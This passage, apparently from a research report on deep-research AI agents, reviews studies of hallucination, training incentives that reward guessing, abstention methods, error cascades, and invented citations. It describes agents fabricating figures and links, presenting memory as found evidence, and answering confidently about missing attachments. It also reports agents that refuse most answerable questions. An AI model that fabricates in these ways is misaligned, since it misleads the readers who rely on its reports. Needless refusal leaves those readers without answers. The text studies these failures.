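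Shorter documents can even help an agent search. *UniCoRn* (2026) compared full documents with versions limited to 512 tokens on BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark of hard, short-answer questions. The agent answered 40.8% of questions correctly with the short versions and 26.4% with the full ones. It also ran about twice as many searches with the short versions, probably because the full documents filled its context. A literature review that needs a paper's methods or limitations would benefit less from shortened documents.

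These results don't show how often an agent presents an abstract as a full reading, but some evidence exists for the more extreme case of a missing attachment. According to Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to Claude, OpenAI removed images from prompts and asked its models about them. Its o3 model gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for the newer GPT-5. Training can apparently reduce this failure, at least when the whole attachment is missing.

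To avoid overclaiming from an abstract, an agent needs to track how much of each source it has read. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026), a study of academic ebook collections, labels its sources as full text, abstract only or mentioned in another source, and limits its claims accordingly. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for systematic reviews, applies a similar rule to data extraction. When it has just the abstract, it fills in a field only if the abstract states or necessarily implies the value, and it must quote the relevant sentence. It may then look for the remaining values on the paper's own pages, such as its trial registration or a preprint, but may not infer them from similar studies.

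## Why the model answers from memory instead of reporting the gap

When a search fails or a page loads without its content, an agent often answers from memory instead of reporting the gap. The first stage of its training taught it to write plausible answers, and later stages have often rewarded it for giving them.

### Where the invented content comes from

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. It picks up many facts this way, but it also learns what statements of a given kind usually look like, even when it doesn't know the fact in question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

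| Source | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek R1 | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |
| The real dissertation | "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

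Any of the four would look normal in a bibliography. The invented titles suit the author's field, and GPT-4o even named the right university and was only one year off on the date.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already argued that a model that predicts text well will invent some facts even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, generalizes the argument by comparing writing statements with judging them. Suppose a test mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors. A model can take this test by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small corrections:

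share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern helps it tell a birthday it has never seen from the 364 wrong dates. If it judges statements about such birthdays no better than chance, it misjudges half of them, and the formula puts its error rate when writing them close to 100%.

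The corrections are small only if the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless at predicting text.

For facts without a pattern, the paper also estimates that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A figure from a single results table is probably this kind of fact, so a model is likely to invent the details that a research report most needs to look up. The GhostCite results fit this explanation, since the models in that study invented far more of the references they dated to 2025 than of those dated to 2000, and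 recent papers have had little time to appear in training text.

These results apply to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a system could look up answers in a fixed database and reply "I don't know" to any other question.

### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train models to decline questions they can't answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model. Some of the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, are active by default and lead it to reply that it has too little information. When a question concerns someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses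 these default features and the model answers. For the unknown name "Michael Batkin", they stay active and the model declines.

The researchers tested this explanation by directly activating the "known answer" features when the model was asked about Batkin. The model then claimed quite consistently that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference. If the model recognizes a name but has little other information about the person, the "known entity" feature may still suppress the default, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. In one example, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name one.

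This may help explain why agents fill gaps on familiar topics. An agent asked how often GPT-4 invents citations in Portuguese legal answers will recognize GPT-4 and have learned a good deal about invented citations, even if its training data never included the figure. Anthropic's experiments did not involve search tools, so applying their findings to deep-research agents is an inference. The method also captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, even on short prompts.

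### Searching to confirm a guess

Model memory also affects what an agent searches for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each search query first appeared, using BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark of hard, short-answer questions with a fixed index. In every model examined, the key information for more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. The share rose during the search and passed 60% in later rounds.

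The agents also made little use of the evidence they found. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

In another test, the researchers removed every document that supported an answer and left the search tool running. They compared the results with the same models' answers without tools. Each model had four attempts per question, and the score is the percentage of questions it answered correctly at least once.

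| Model | Without search | With search, but no supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

When their searches found nothing useful, these agents scored far worse than they did without search, though in principle they could have scored as well by answering from memory. The researchers conclude that agents tend to form a guess and then use search to confirm it. If the search doesn't confirm a correct guess, an agent may drop it and follow one of the misleading documents left in the index.

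Differences in the instructions probably explain part of the drop. The prompt without search told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid "unsupported speculation". Because the scoring counts a missing answer as wrong, some of the lost points may come from agents that declined to give an answer they couldn't support. Another prompt discouraged declining by requiring a final answer from any agent that reached its limit on steps or text.

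The result also differs from the earlier experiment with deleted Wikipedia passages, where Claude Opus 5.5 still answered over 40% of questions correctly from memory. Those questions were much simpler, and a model is less likely to abandon a simple fact it recalls with high confidence. The finding about queries is better evidence that agents search for what they already suspect, because it doesn't depend on comparing scores.

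Starting a search from a guess often works well, and human experts do it too, but it makes errors harder to notice because a search for a specific claim tends to return pages that repeat it. For example, suppose an agent remembers that chatbots "make things up 3% to 27% of the time". If it searches for those numbers, it will find several pages that contain them, and it can then cite one for a claim it had settled on before searching.

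To reduce the role of memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, the 11 models scored 28.0–43.2%, compared with 51.4–77.3% on the original BrowseComp. People did about equally well on both sets, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the original ones. On BrowseComp, agents had finished many questions after very few searches, as if checking an answer they already had. They finished few of the new questions that quickly.

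### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers could train models to report a gap, but the usual way of grading them encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct therefore earns p points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 right. The second scores 76 and the first 70, even though the second made 24 false statements and the first made none.

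Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented content. They argue that new hallucination tests won't solve the problem while the main benchmarks reward guessing, because developers optimize for those.

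Retrieval can reduce how often a model has to guess, but when retrieval fails, right-or-wrong grading still favors guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalizing wrong answers in existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in the instructions. A question might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. For a confidence threshold t, the penalty is t / (1 − t). (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets a model adjust to it. If the penalty is unstated, whether a model that often abstains outscores one that usually answers may depend on the penalty the grader chose.

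### When answering pays

The same reasoning applies to the rewards used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and the training adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more common. EchoSpec, the training method that Yang and colleagues developed against repeated false claims, includes a penalty λ for wrong answers, like the score that the CustomGPT.ai researchers proposed for finished products. An answer earns p − λ(1 − p), or p(1 + λ) − λ, on average. This is above 0, the reward for abstaining, only if:

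p > λ / (1 + λ)

The table shows how the penalty changes the best choice.

| Penalty λ | Answer only if p is above | Expected reward at p = 40% | At p = 60% | At p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

An agent that has a 60% chance of being right should answer if λ is 0 or 1 and abstain if λ is 3. The rule works only if the agent can estimate its own chances, and the reward alone doesn't guarantee that it can.

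A penalty on wrong answers also doesn't depend on whether the answer came from evidence or confident memory. If a model is 95% sure of a date it never looked up, stating the date has a higher expected reward than abstaining under all three penalties. Yang and colleagues therefore give a correct answer only a quarter of the usual reward when the agent has not retrieved the primary evidence. They set λ at 0.1, so on a question that has an answer, the confidence above which answering beats abstaining is about 9% with the evidence and 0.1 / (0.25 + 0.1), or about 29%, without it. When the evidence has been deleted from the index, abstaining earns the full reward of 1.

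### What exact-match training does to abstention

Search-R1, which almost never abstained in the earlier deletion test, was trained with rewards for exactly matching the reference answer. Under that reward λ is 0, so any guess is worth making.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same recipe and a prompt that allowed it to abstain. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence they had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to 3–14% across three runs.

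One of the deleted facts was the preferred childhood nickname of the American football player Colin Kaepernick. The model trained on exact matches made up a plausible nickname. Search-R1 repeated nearly the same query three times and then gave a vague answer. The EchoSpec model tried three different queries, found no support in the passages and abstained.

All the models in this test abstained only 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Much of their abstention, including the untrained model's 47% rate, was therefore general caution rather than good judgment. Exact-match training removed nearly all of that abstention.

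Adding a penalty for wrong answers is not enough if the training procedure cancels out its size. A common method called GRPO has the model attempt each question several times, then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose that, in six attempts at a question, the model abstains three times and answers wrongly three times. If the penalty, λ, is 0.1, the average reward is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so abstentions score +1 and wrong answers −1. If λ is 3, the average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the scores are the same. The size of the penalty therefore makes no difference on questions where the model only abstains or answers wrongly.

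In practice, this made the model far too cautious. Under standard GRPO with λ at 0.1, it abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. When Yang and colleagues left out the division, the penalty worked as intended. In a simplified version of their training, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on questions whose evidence had been deleted from 31.3% to 44.9%. Accuracy on questions with intact evidence fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

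### When the training index has gaps

Retrieval gaps can also occur during training, and the agent may then earn rewards for guessing. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found such gaps in the 2018 Wikipedia collection that many researchers use to train search agents. The collection was missing 295,331 of the documents that three standard question sets list as evidence. Of the 9,000 questions they had selected for training, 3,321 lacked retrievable evidence.

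Such questions would do little harm if the agent always failed them. GRPO learns only from differences between attempts, so a question that the agent gets wrong every time teaches it nothing. But an agent trained with the Search-R1 method answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once:

| Result on questions without retrievable evidence | Questions | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
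| Every attempt wrong | 1,624 | None |
| Some attempts right, some wrong | 866 | Rewards the attempts that were right |
| Every attempt right | 831 | None |

The 866 questions in the middle row make up nearly 10% of the training set. On these questions, training probably often rewarded the model for a lucky or remembered answer after a failed search, though some correct answers may have come from other documents that contained them. Three other training methods produced between 698 and 890 such questions, so the problem isn't specific to one method.

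To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and trained the agents again. Agents trained on the incomplete collection scored 2–6 percentage points lower than those trained on the complete one, even when both were tested on the same collection. This difference was larger than the one between training methods. When the researchers instead dropped every question with missing evidence, the gap shrank to about one point or less.

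The study measured how accurate agents were, not how often they declined to answer. It shows that gaps in training make agents worse at the task, but it doesn't show directly that those gaps make agents more willing to fabricate. Rewarding the final answer doesn't necessarily improve searching either. With the Search-R1 method, a trained agent's next query found 37.2% of the supporting documents on average, compared with 41.7% when the untrained model wrote the query from the same point in the search.

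In these studies, researchers trained only open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results can't show how companies train commercial agents. The same incentive exists, though, wherever developers reward correct answers and ignore the evidence behind them.

### Training agents to abstain

Developers could reward abstention directly. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability of being correct, is above r. This threshold matches the earlier rule's when r = λ / (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, a reward of 0.5 for abstaining sets the same threshold as a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

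Abstaining is much easier to learn than searching. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several facts. When they started from the ordinary model and gave a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly. By the threshold rule, it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being correct. The division step in GRPO may explain the collapse. If every other attempt in a group fails, an attempt with a reward of 0.05 is reinforced as strongly as one with a reward of 1.

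Their method, AWA-RL, adjusts the reward to each question. Before the abstention training, the researchers estimate how often the model answers each question correctly. The basic reward for abstaining is then:

r = 1 − p^γ

Here γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, if the model gets a question right 30% of the time, the reward for abstaining is 0.7, so it should abstain. With γ at 0.2, the reward for abstaining on the same question is only about 0.21, so it should answer. The break-even point falls from a 50% chance of success to about 25%. During training, the method also lowers the reward if the model abstains more than expected and raises it if the model abstains too little.

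The table shows results for a model that had first learned to search from 5,000 examples produced by a stronger model. The results are averages over three sets of questions, and every question has an answer.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |
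| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

With γ at 0.2, the model refused 18 more questions out of every 100 than it did without a reward for abstaining. Wrong answers fell by about 16 and correct ones by about 2. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. A fixed reward of 0.2 reduced wrong answers by about as much but correct ones by three times as much.

Simpler approaches worked less well. Adding refusals to the initial training raised the refusal rate to only 11–13%, whether they made up 10% or 30% of the examples. Adding unanswerable questions to the reinforcement learning had almost no effect on the model that had already learned to search, but a model that had not yet learned to search refused 52.2% of the time when such questions made up 30% of the total.

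AWA-RL's improvement did not carry over to another test. When Yang and colleagues ran the released model on questions with deleted evidence, it never explicitly abstained. It guessed wrongly in 26.8% of the runs they examined. In most of the others, it had used up its four searches and attempted a fifth. If a deep-research system then forced a final report, many of those unfinished runs would end in guesses. This suggests that an agent can learn when to abstain in one setting without learning to recognize missing evidence in general. It doesn't contradict the original results, because the tests used different questions and software.

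A drawback of EchoSpec's training is that the model also abstains on questions whose evidence is in the index. The Qwen2.5-7B version abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% of those with the evidence intact. For a version based on Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 52.5% and 25.0%. Some refusals with the evidence intact were reasonable, because an agent can fail to find evidence that is there.

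The refused questions were also mostly ones that other agents got wrong. On seven standard question sets, the Llama version of EchoSpec refused 33.7% of the questions. The same base model trained on exact matches answered nearly all of them, but it was right on only 19.6% of those that EchoSpec refused. Abstaining therefore avoided about four wrong answers for each correct one it gave up.

### When memory is right

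That lost fifth is the main argument against a strict rule that an agent may state only what it has retrieved, because memory is often correct. Without any search, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, some questions had no retrievable evidence, and the agent answered a quarter of those correctly every time. The loss could be larger for the strongest models. When researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 to answer only from its search results, most of the answers it withheld on one question set were correct.

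A remembered answer can also be the best lead available. If a model recalls the title of a paper that its search tool can't find, a person with library access may locate the paper in a minute, so an agent that replies only "not found" omits a useful lead.

But readers can't use benchmark accuracy to decide which statements in a report to trust. A correct date and an invented one read the same, as the dissertation titles do, and readers have no reference answer to check them against. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on the facts that matter most in a report on a fast-moving subject. The models that answered 20–45% of BrowseComp questions from memory answered fewer than 2% of the questions about recent, obscure events.

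The agent can keep the information and still be honest about it by labeling the claim as unsupported. In a report on hallucination rates, it might write:

> GPT-4 invented about 18% of its references in a 2023 test. This figure comes from the model's memory. The search did not find the study, so the figure needs to be checked before it is used.

Right-or-wrong grading gives a model no credit for the last two sentences. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes (correct, wrong and "I don't know") leave out hedged answers. To train a model to label its claims, the reward would have to treat a labeled guess differently from an unlabeled one.

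The label also has to depend on what the agent retrieved, not on the model's confidence, since a claim recalled with high confidence is still unsupported. Agents often search for claims the model already rates as likely, so finding a page that contains the claim isn't enough to remove the label. If the agent finds only a news article that repeats the 18%, it should report that the article is its only source and keep looking for the study.

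## How one unsupported claim spreads through a long report

A deep-research agent works from its own notes as well as from web pages, and the notes often don't show which statements are guesses. If the agent records an unsupported claim early, it may later treat the claim as a finding, search for more about it and base new claims on it.

### From a guess to a premise

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, traced this process in the log of an agent that had to identify a snooker match. The clues concerned the players' scores, the loser's career and the referee. The agent's mistake developed in three steps:

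1. After looking at several players and tournaments, the agent picked the final of the 2021 UK Championship, which Zhao Xintong won against Luca Brecel. It had not checked whether the match fit all the clues.
2. It then called the match a "strong candidate" and searched for details about it, such as when Zhao turned professional and when the referee qualified for international matches. It stopped looking for other matches.
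3. One clue said that the loser had turned professional between 2010 and 2017. The agent found that Zhao had done so in 2016 and counted the clue as satisfied, although Zhao had won. Its final answer still relied on this match.

Most of the automated checkers tested on this log caught the confusion between winner and loser but missed the unsupported choice of match that led to it. Wang and colleagues built a tool that lists an agent's claims, checks each one against the log and traces which later steps rely on it. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the tool identified the first error in 24.1% of 1,000 faulty runs, compared with 11.3% when the model read the log without the tool.

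A bad guess can misdirect an agent's search without ending up in the answer. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), an agent decided on its fifth turn that a company in the question was Coca-Cola, when it was Bumble Bee Seafoods. This led it to the wrong city, and it spent more than 30 turns searching for a song that doesn't exist. The same searches could have identified the right company, but the agent kept changing its queries instead of rechecking the company. It finally reported that it could not find the answer.

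*Self-Correcting Long-Horizon Search Agents via Tree-Structured Memory* (2026) points out that conclusions drawn from a claim can remain after the claim itself is corrected. Suppose an agent compares two hallucination rates, concludes that hallucination has increased, and drafts a section explaining why. If it later learns that the two rates measure different things, it may delete the comparison but keep the explanation.

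Past errors can also make a model less accurate in general. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes on simple, repetitive tasks when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Removing older turns helped, but telling the model to check its work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were just as susceptible, but reasoning before answering removed the effect. Reasoning probably offers less protection against a false premise, since valid reasoning from one can still lead to a false conclusion.

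### Early errors in six research agents

Zhan and colleagues looked for such chains of errors with DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks they published in January 2026 and have since revised. They tested five commercial deep-research agents and an open-source one from Salesforce, and checked the agents' intermediate steps as well as their reports.

To separate fabrication from misattribution, the researchers check each cited claim in a report against the documents it cites and, if those don't support it, against everything else the agent retrieved. They check each claim in the agent's intermediate notes against all the retrieved documents first, then check whether it follows from earlier supported claims.

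These results are from the first version of the study. The score for ignored evidence runs from 0 to 1 and rises when an agent skips relevant passages in favor of less relevant ones.

| Agent | Claims fabricated or misattributed | Ignored evidence | User requirements never addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 21.7% | 0.28 | 18.7% |
| OpenAI | 22.1% | 0.31 | 4.0% |
| Perplexity | 22.2% | 0.39 | 18.7% |
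| Qwen | 23.1% | 0.24 | 10.7% |
| Grok | 27.4% | 0.48 | Not measured |
| Salesforce | 32.3% | 0.10 | 28.8% |

The agents made different kinds of errors. OpenAI's and Grok's agents fabricated about 15% of their claims but cited the wrong source for relatively few. Salesforce's agent cited the wrong source for more than 20% of its claims.

The researchers then linked each unsupported claim to the earlier ones it followed from. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run. Salesforce's agent was more stable early on, and over 40% of its errors came in the last third. The other three agents did not show enough of their intermediate work for this analysis.

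Some of the early peak is expected, because an error in the first third of a run can lead to others throughout the rest of it. The links also don't prove that the agent would have avoided the later error without the earlier one. Only about 1.7% of the Gemini agent's planned actions relied on an unsupported claim, though a single such action can still misdirect a run, as happened with the Coca-Cola guess.

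The agents also favored evidence they found early. Later searches returned more relevant documents, but the agents used fewer passages from them. Zhan and colleagues suggest that early findings fill the agent's context and leave less attention for better evidence. On 20 test questions, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent barely changed how much it relied on early evidence.

Repeated evidence also had an advantage. The researchers grouped passages with similar content and found that agents were more likely to ignore small groups than large ones, even when both were about equally relevant. The counting method may explain part of this, because a group counts as used if the agent uses any passage in it, so a large group has more chances to be counted. If agents do prefer repeated evidence, primary evidence that appears on only one page is at a further disadvantage.

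### What happens when an agent starts with the wrong belief

In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of early beliefs more directly by choosing an agent's starting belief. They ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and started an open-source research agent, running on GPT-4o, from either the most or the least plausible one. They then measured how many of the conclusions the agent accepted were contradicted by evidence it found later.

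Later evidence contradicted 24.0% of the agent's conclusions when the agent started from the most plausible belief, and 46.4% when it started from the least plausible one. On one of the two benchmarks, starting from the least plausible belief also reduced the share of expected findings in the agent's reports from 17.5% to 12.9%.

In another test, the researchers planted early evidence for a claim. In 56.2% of runs, the agent accepted the claim before finding independent support on the web.

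The repair, also called DeepRewind, records which conclusions depend on which evidence. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a language model estimates how hard it would be to reverse, and the system blocks it if it is too risky. If later evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion, the system withdraws that conclusion and anything that depended on it, but keeps findings that have other support. This addresses the leftover section that explains a rise that never happened.

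With DeepRewind, later evidence contradicted 8.5% of conclusions after the good start and 20.2% after the bad one. Runs took about 14% longer. The researchers measured contradicted conclusions only with GPT-4o, but also tested report quality with three newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Across all four models, the share of expected findings in the reports rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

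### Guessing too often and refusing too often

An agent could also stop errors from spreading by declining to answer when the evidence falls short. DeepHalluBench tests this with 25 questions that the researchers altered to have no answer. For example, changing a date can leave no person who fits every condition. The correct response is to report that there is no answer. Another 25 short-answer questions, from the BrowseComp benchmark, do have answers.

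The counts below follow from the percentages that Zhan and colleagues published:

| Agent | 25 answerable questions: correct / refused / wrong | 25 questions with no answer: refused / answered anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 / 7 / 15 | 0 / 25 |
| Grok | 6 / 3 / 16 | 2 / 23 |
| OpenAI | 7 / 4 / 14 | 7 / 18 |
| Perplexity | 4 / 13 / 8 | 8 / 17 |
| Qwen | 0 / 12 / 13 | 18 / 7 |
| Salesforce | 0 / 20 / 5 | 20 / 5 |

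Gemini and Grok almost never rejected unanswerable questions, and all seven of Gemini's refusals were on answerable ones. Qwen and Salesforce rejected most of the unanswerable questions but answered none of the answerable ones correctly. Qwen's agent gave wrong answers to 13 of the answerable questions, so caution alone does not explain its results.

Overall accuracy does not show this problem. Salesforce and Qwen had the highest scores, 40% and 36%, only because half the questions had no answer. A program that refused every question would have scored 50%. If one question in ten had no answer, Salesforce would score 8% and OpenAI 28% at the same refusal and accuracy rates.

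When an agent's searches find no evidence, refusing is the honest response, even if the answer exists somewhere. Zhan and colleagues call Salesforce's and Qwen's agents over-conservative, but they also suggest that poor retrieval may explain many of the refusals. Judged by honesty, Salesforce's 20 refusals on answerable questions are better than Gemini's 15 wrong answers, although they were no more useful to someone who needed the answer.

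*MARO* (November 2026) found the same trade-off when it compared several setups of a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports. One setup refused all ten unanswerable questions in each run, but also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Another did better on the answerable questions but never clearly refused an unanswerable one. It usually acknowledged the gap and then offered related information.

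Whether the second setup looks reliable depends on whether such a response counts as abstaining. In a long research run, a later step could also reuse the related information without the caveat.

Some training encourages models to guess, and recent models can still have a strong tendency to do so. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, for example, almost never abstained in the deletion test by Chandradevan and colleagues.

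### Poor searches and fabricated details

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, published in December 2025, examines how failed searches and fabrication occur together in full reports. Experts wrote detailed requirements for the 100 research tasks in its test set, FINDER. The OPPO AI Agent Team then used about 1,000 reports from different agents to develop DEFT, a list of 14 failure types, with help from language models and human experts.

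The most common type of failure was "strategic content fabrication", at 18.95%, followed by insufficient gathering of outside information, at 16.30%. These are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show what proportion of reports contained a fabrication.

In one case of fabrication, the Kimi K2 essay gave a 30.2% return for Duan Yongping's fund and then compared it with a global stock index, so one unsupported number led to a second claim. The essay also claimed that Duan bought $60 million of Apple shares in six weeks. It said he assumed that 350 million wealthy Chinese customers would each spend $1,000 on smartphones every 30 months. That number of customers would be about a quarter of China's population.

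Insufficient information gathering and fabrication tended to occur together, which the OPPO team interprets as poor retrieval leading to "confident fabrications". This is only a correlation, and a difficult task or a weak model could cause both. The definitions also overlap. Relying too heavily on internal knowledge counts as insufficient information gathering, so the same passage could receive both labels.

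Retrieval failures and writing failures also don't always rise together. The published scores imply that, across the 100 tasks, Kimi K2 had fewer retrieval failures than OpenAI's o3 deep-research agent (38 versus 74) but more writing failures (87 versus 71). This comparison is only a rough check, because writing failures include repetition and formatting errors as well as fabrication.

DEFT's word "strategic" implies an intent to deceive that its evidence can't establish. Its definition describes an agent that invents content to create a false impression of credibility, but the team studied only what agents did and wrote. A model trained to write plausible text could produce the same essay without that intent.

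Some of the fabrication labels may also be wrong. In a sample analysis from the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro dismissed two dates in July 2025 as "entirely false future events", although the study appeared five months after those dates. The agent may still have invented the dates, but Gemini's reason for rejecting them was wrong.

### How much retrieval gaps explain

Wang and colleagues' results seem to suggest that retrieval is a minor problem. They divided 2,790 agent runs into steps, and experts marked the steps that contained harmful errors. Experts found such errors in 2.9% of retrieval steps, 60.5% of steps where the agent chose between candidate answers, and 51.8% of steps where it wrote its final answer.

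However, the experts did not count a failed search as an error. They marked a step only if the agent introduced or relied on a faulty judgment that affected the answer. If a search missed a document and the agent then guessed, they would usually mark the later step. Searches could therefore have failed often even though the error rate for retrieval was low. The low rate shows that most of the harm came from what agents did with the results, when they could still have reported a gap.

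DeepHalluBench can't settle the question either, because it treats search engines as external and doesn't score the search stage. Zhan and colleagues found that wrong answers most often began with a fabrication in the agent's intermediate summaries, but they didn't test whether the agent would have avoided the fabrication if the search had returned the right document. The earlier experiments that deleted or supplied evidence are better suited to that question.

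Agents clearly made some errors even after retrieving useful evidence, so better search alone would not have fixed them. Grok's and Perplexity's agents, for example, found reasonably relevant documents but scored highest for ignoring evidence.

The error rates also don't represent ordinary use. Apart from the 25 altered questions, the first version of DeepHalluBench kept the tasks on which Gemini's agent hallucinated most, which makes comparing that agent with the others unfair. The revised version uses two open-source agents that are not among the six tested to select tasks.

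Most of the products and models in these studies are also from 2025. FINDER tested agents based on models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, DeepHalluBench tested products launched by 2025, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The DeepRewind results with GPT-5.4 are more recent, but they measure report quality, not how often the agent fabricated content.

In DeepHalluBench, agents fabricated more when answering short-answer questions than when writing open-ended reports. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a question with one exact answer exposes a failed search, while a long report gives the agent enough general material to "mask retrieval gaps". Misattribution was more common in the long reports, which contain many more citations.

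## What citation checks catch and what they miss

Citations let readers check a long report, but what they catch depends on how thoroughly they check. The cited source has to exist, be about the topic, and support the exact claim. Software can confirm in seconds that the source exists, and the title is often enough to tell whether it is about the topic. To confirm that it supports the claim, someone has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence in the report.

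Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ReportBench*, describe a citation that passes the first two tests and fails the third. In July 2025 they gave AI systems 100 assignments based on published literature surveys. In one report, OpenAI's deep-research agent credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a method of training models to write database queries by rewarding each query that returns the right answer. The linked paper exists and describes a reward scheme for this task, but Kulkarni is not one of its authors. A researcher of that name did publish on the subject, and Li and colleagues suspect that the model picked up this work in training and attached the name to the wrong paper.

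Another citation from the same tests fails at the first step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running with a search tool, made a claim about counting bus passengers with cameras and linked to a nonexistent page on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers.

### Invented links and dead links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026) applied the first test to the links that ten commercial systems gave when answering 100 research questions. Two were deep-research agents, and the other eight were models that run a simpler search before answering.

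The researchers requested each link and counted it as broken if the site returned an error or did not respond. They made an exception for sites that refused access, since these usually block automated visitors and the page still exists. They then looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as dead if the archive had a copy from any date, which meant the page had once existed, and as invented if it had none.

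Depending on the system, 3.0–13.3% of the links were invented, and 5.4–18.5% were broken, including the invented ones. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Invented | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
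| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

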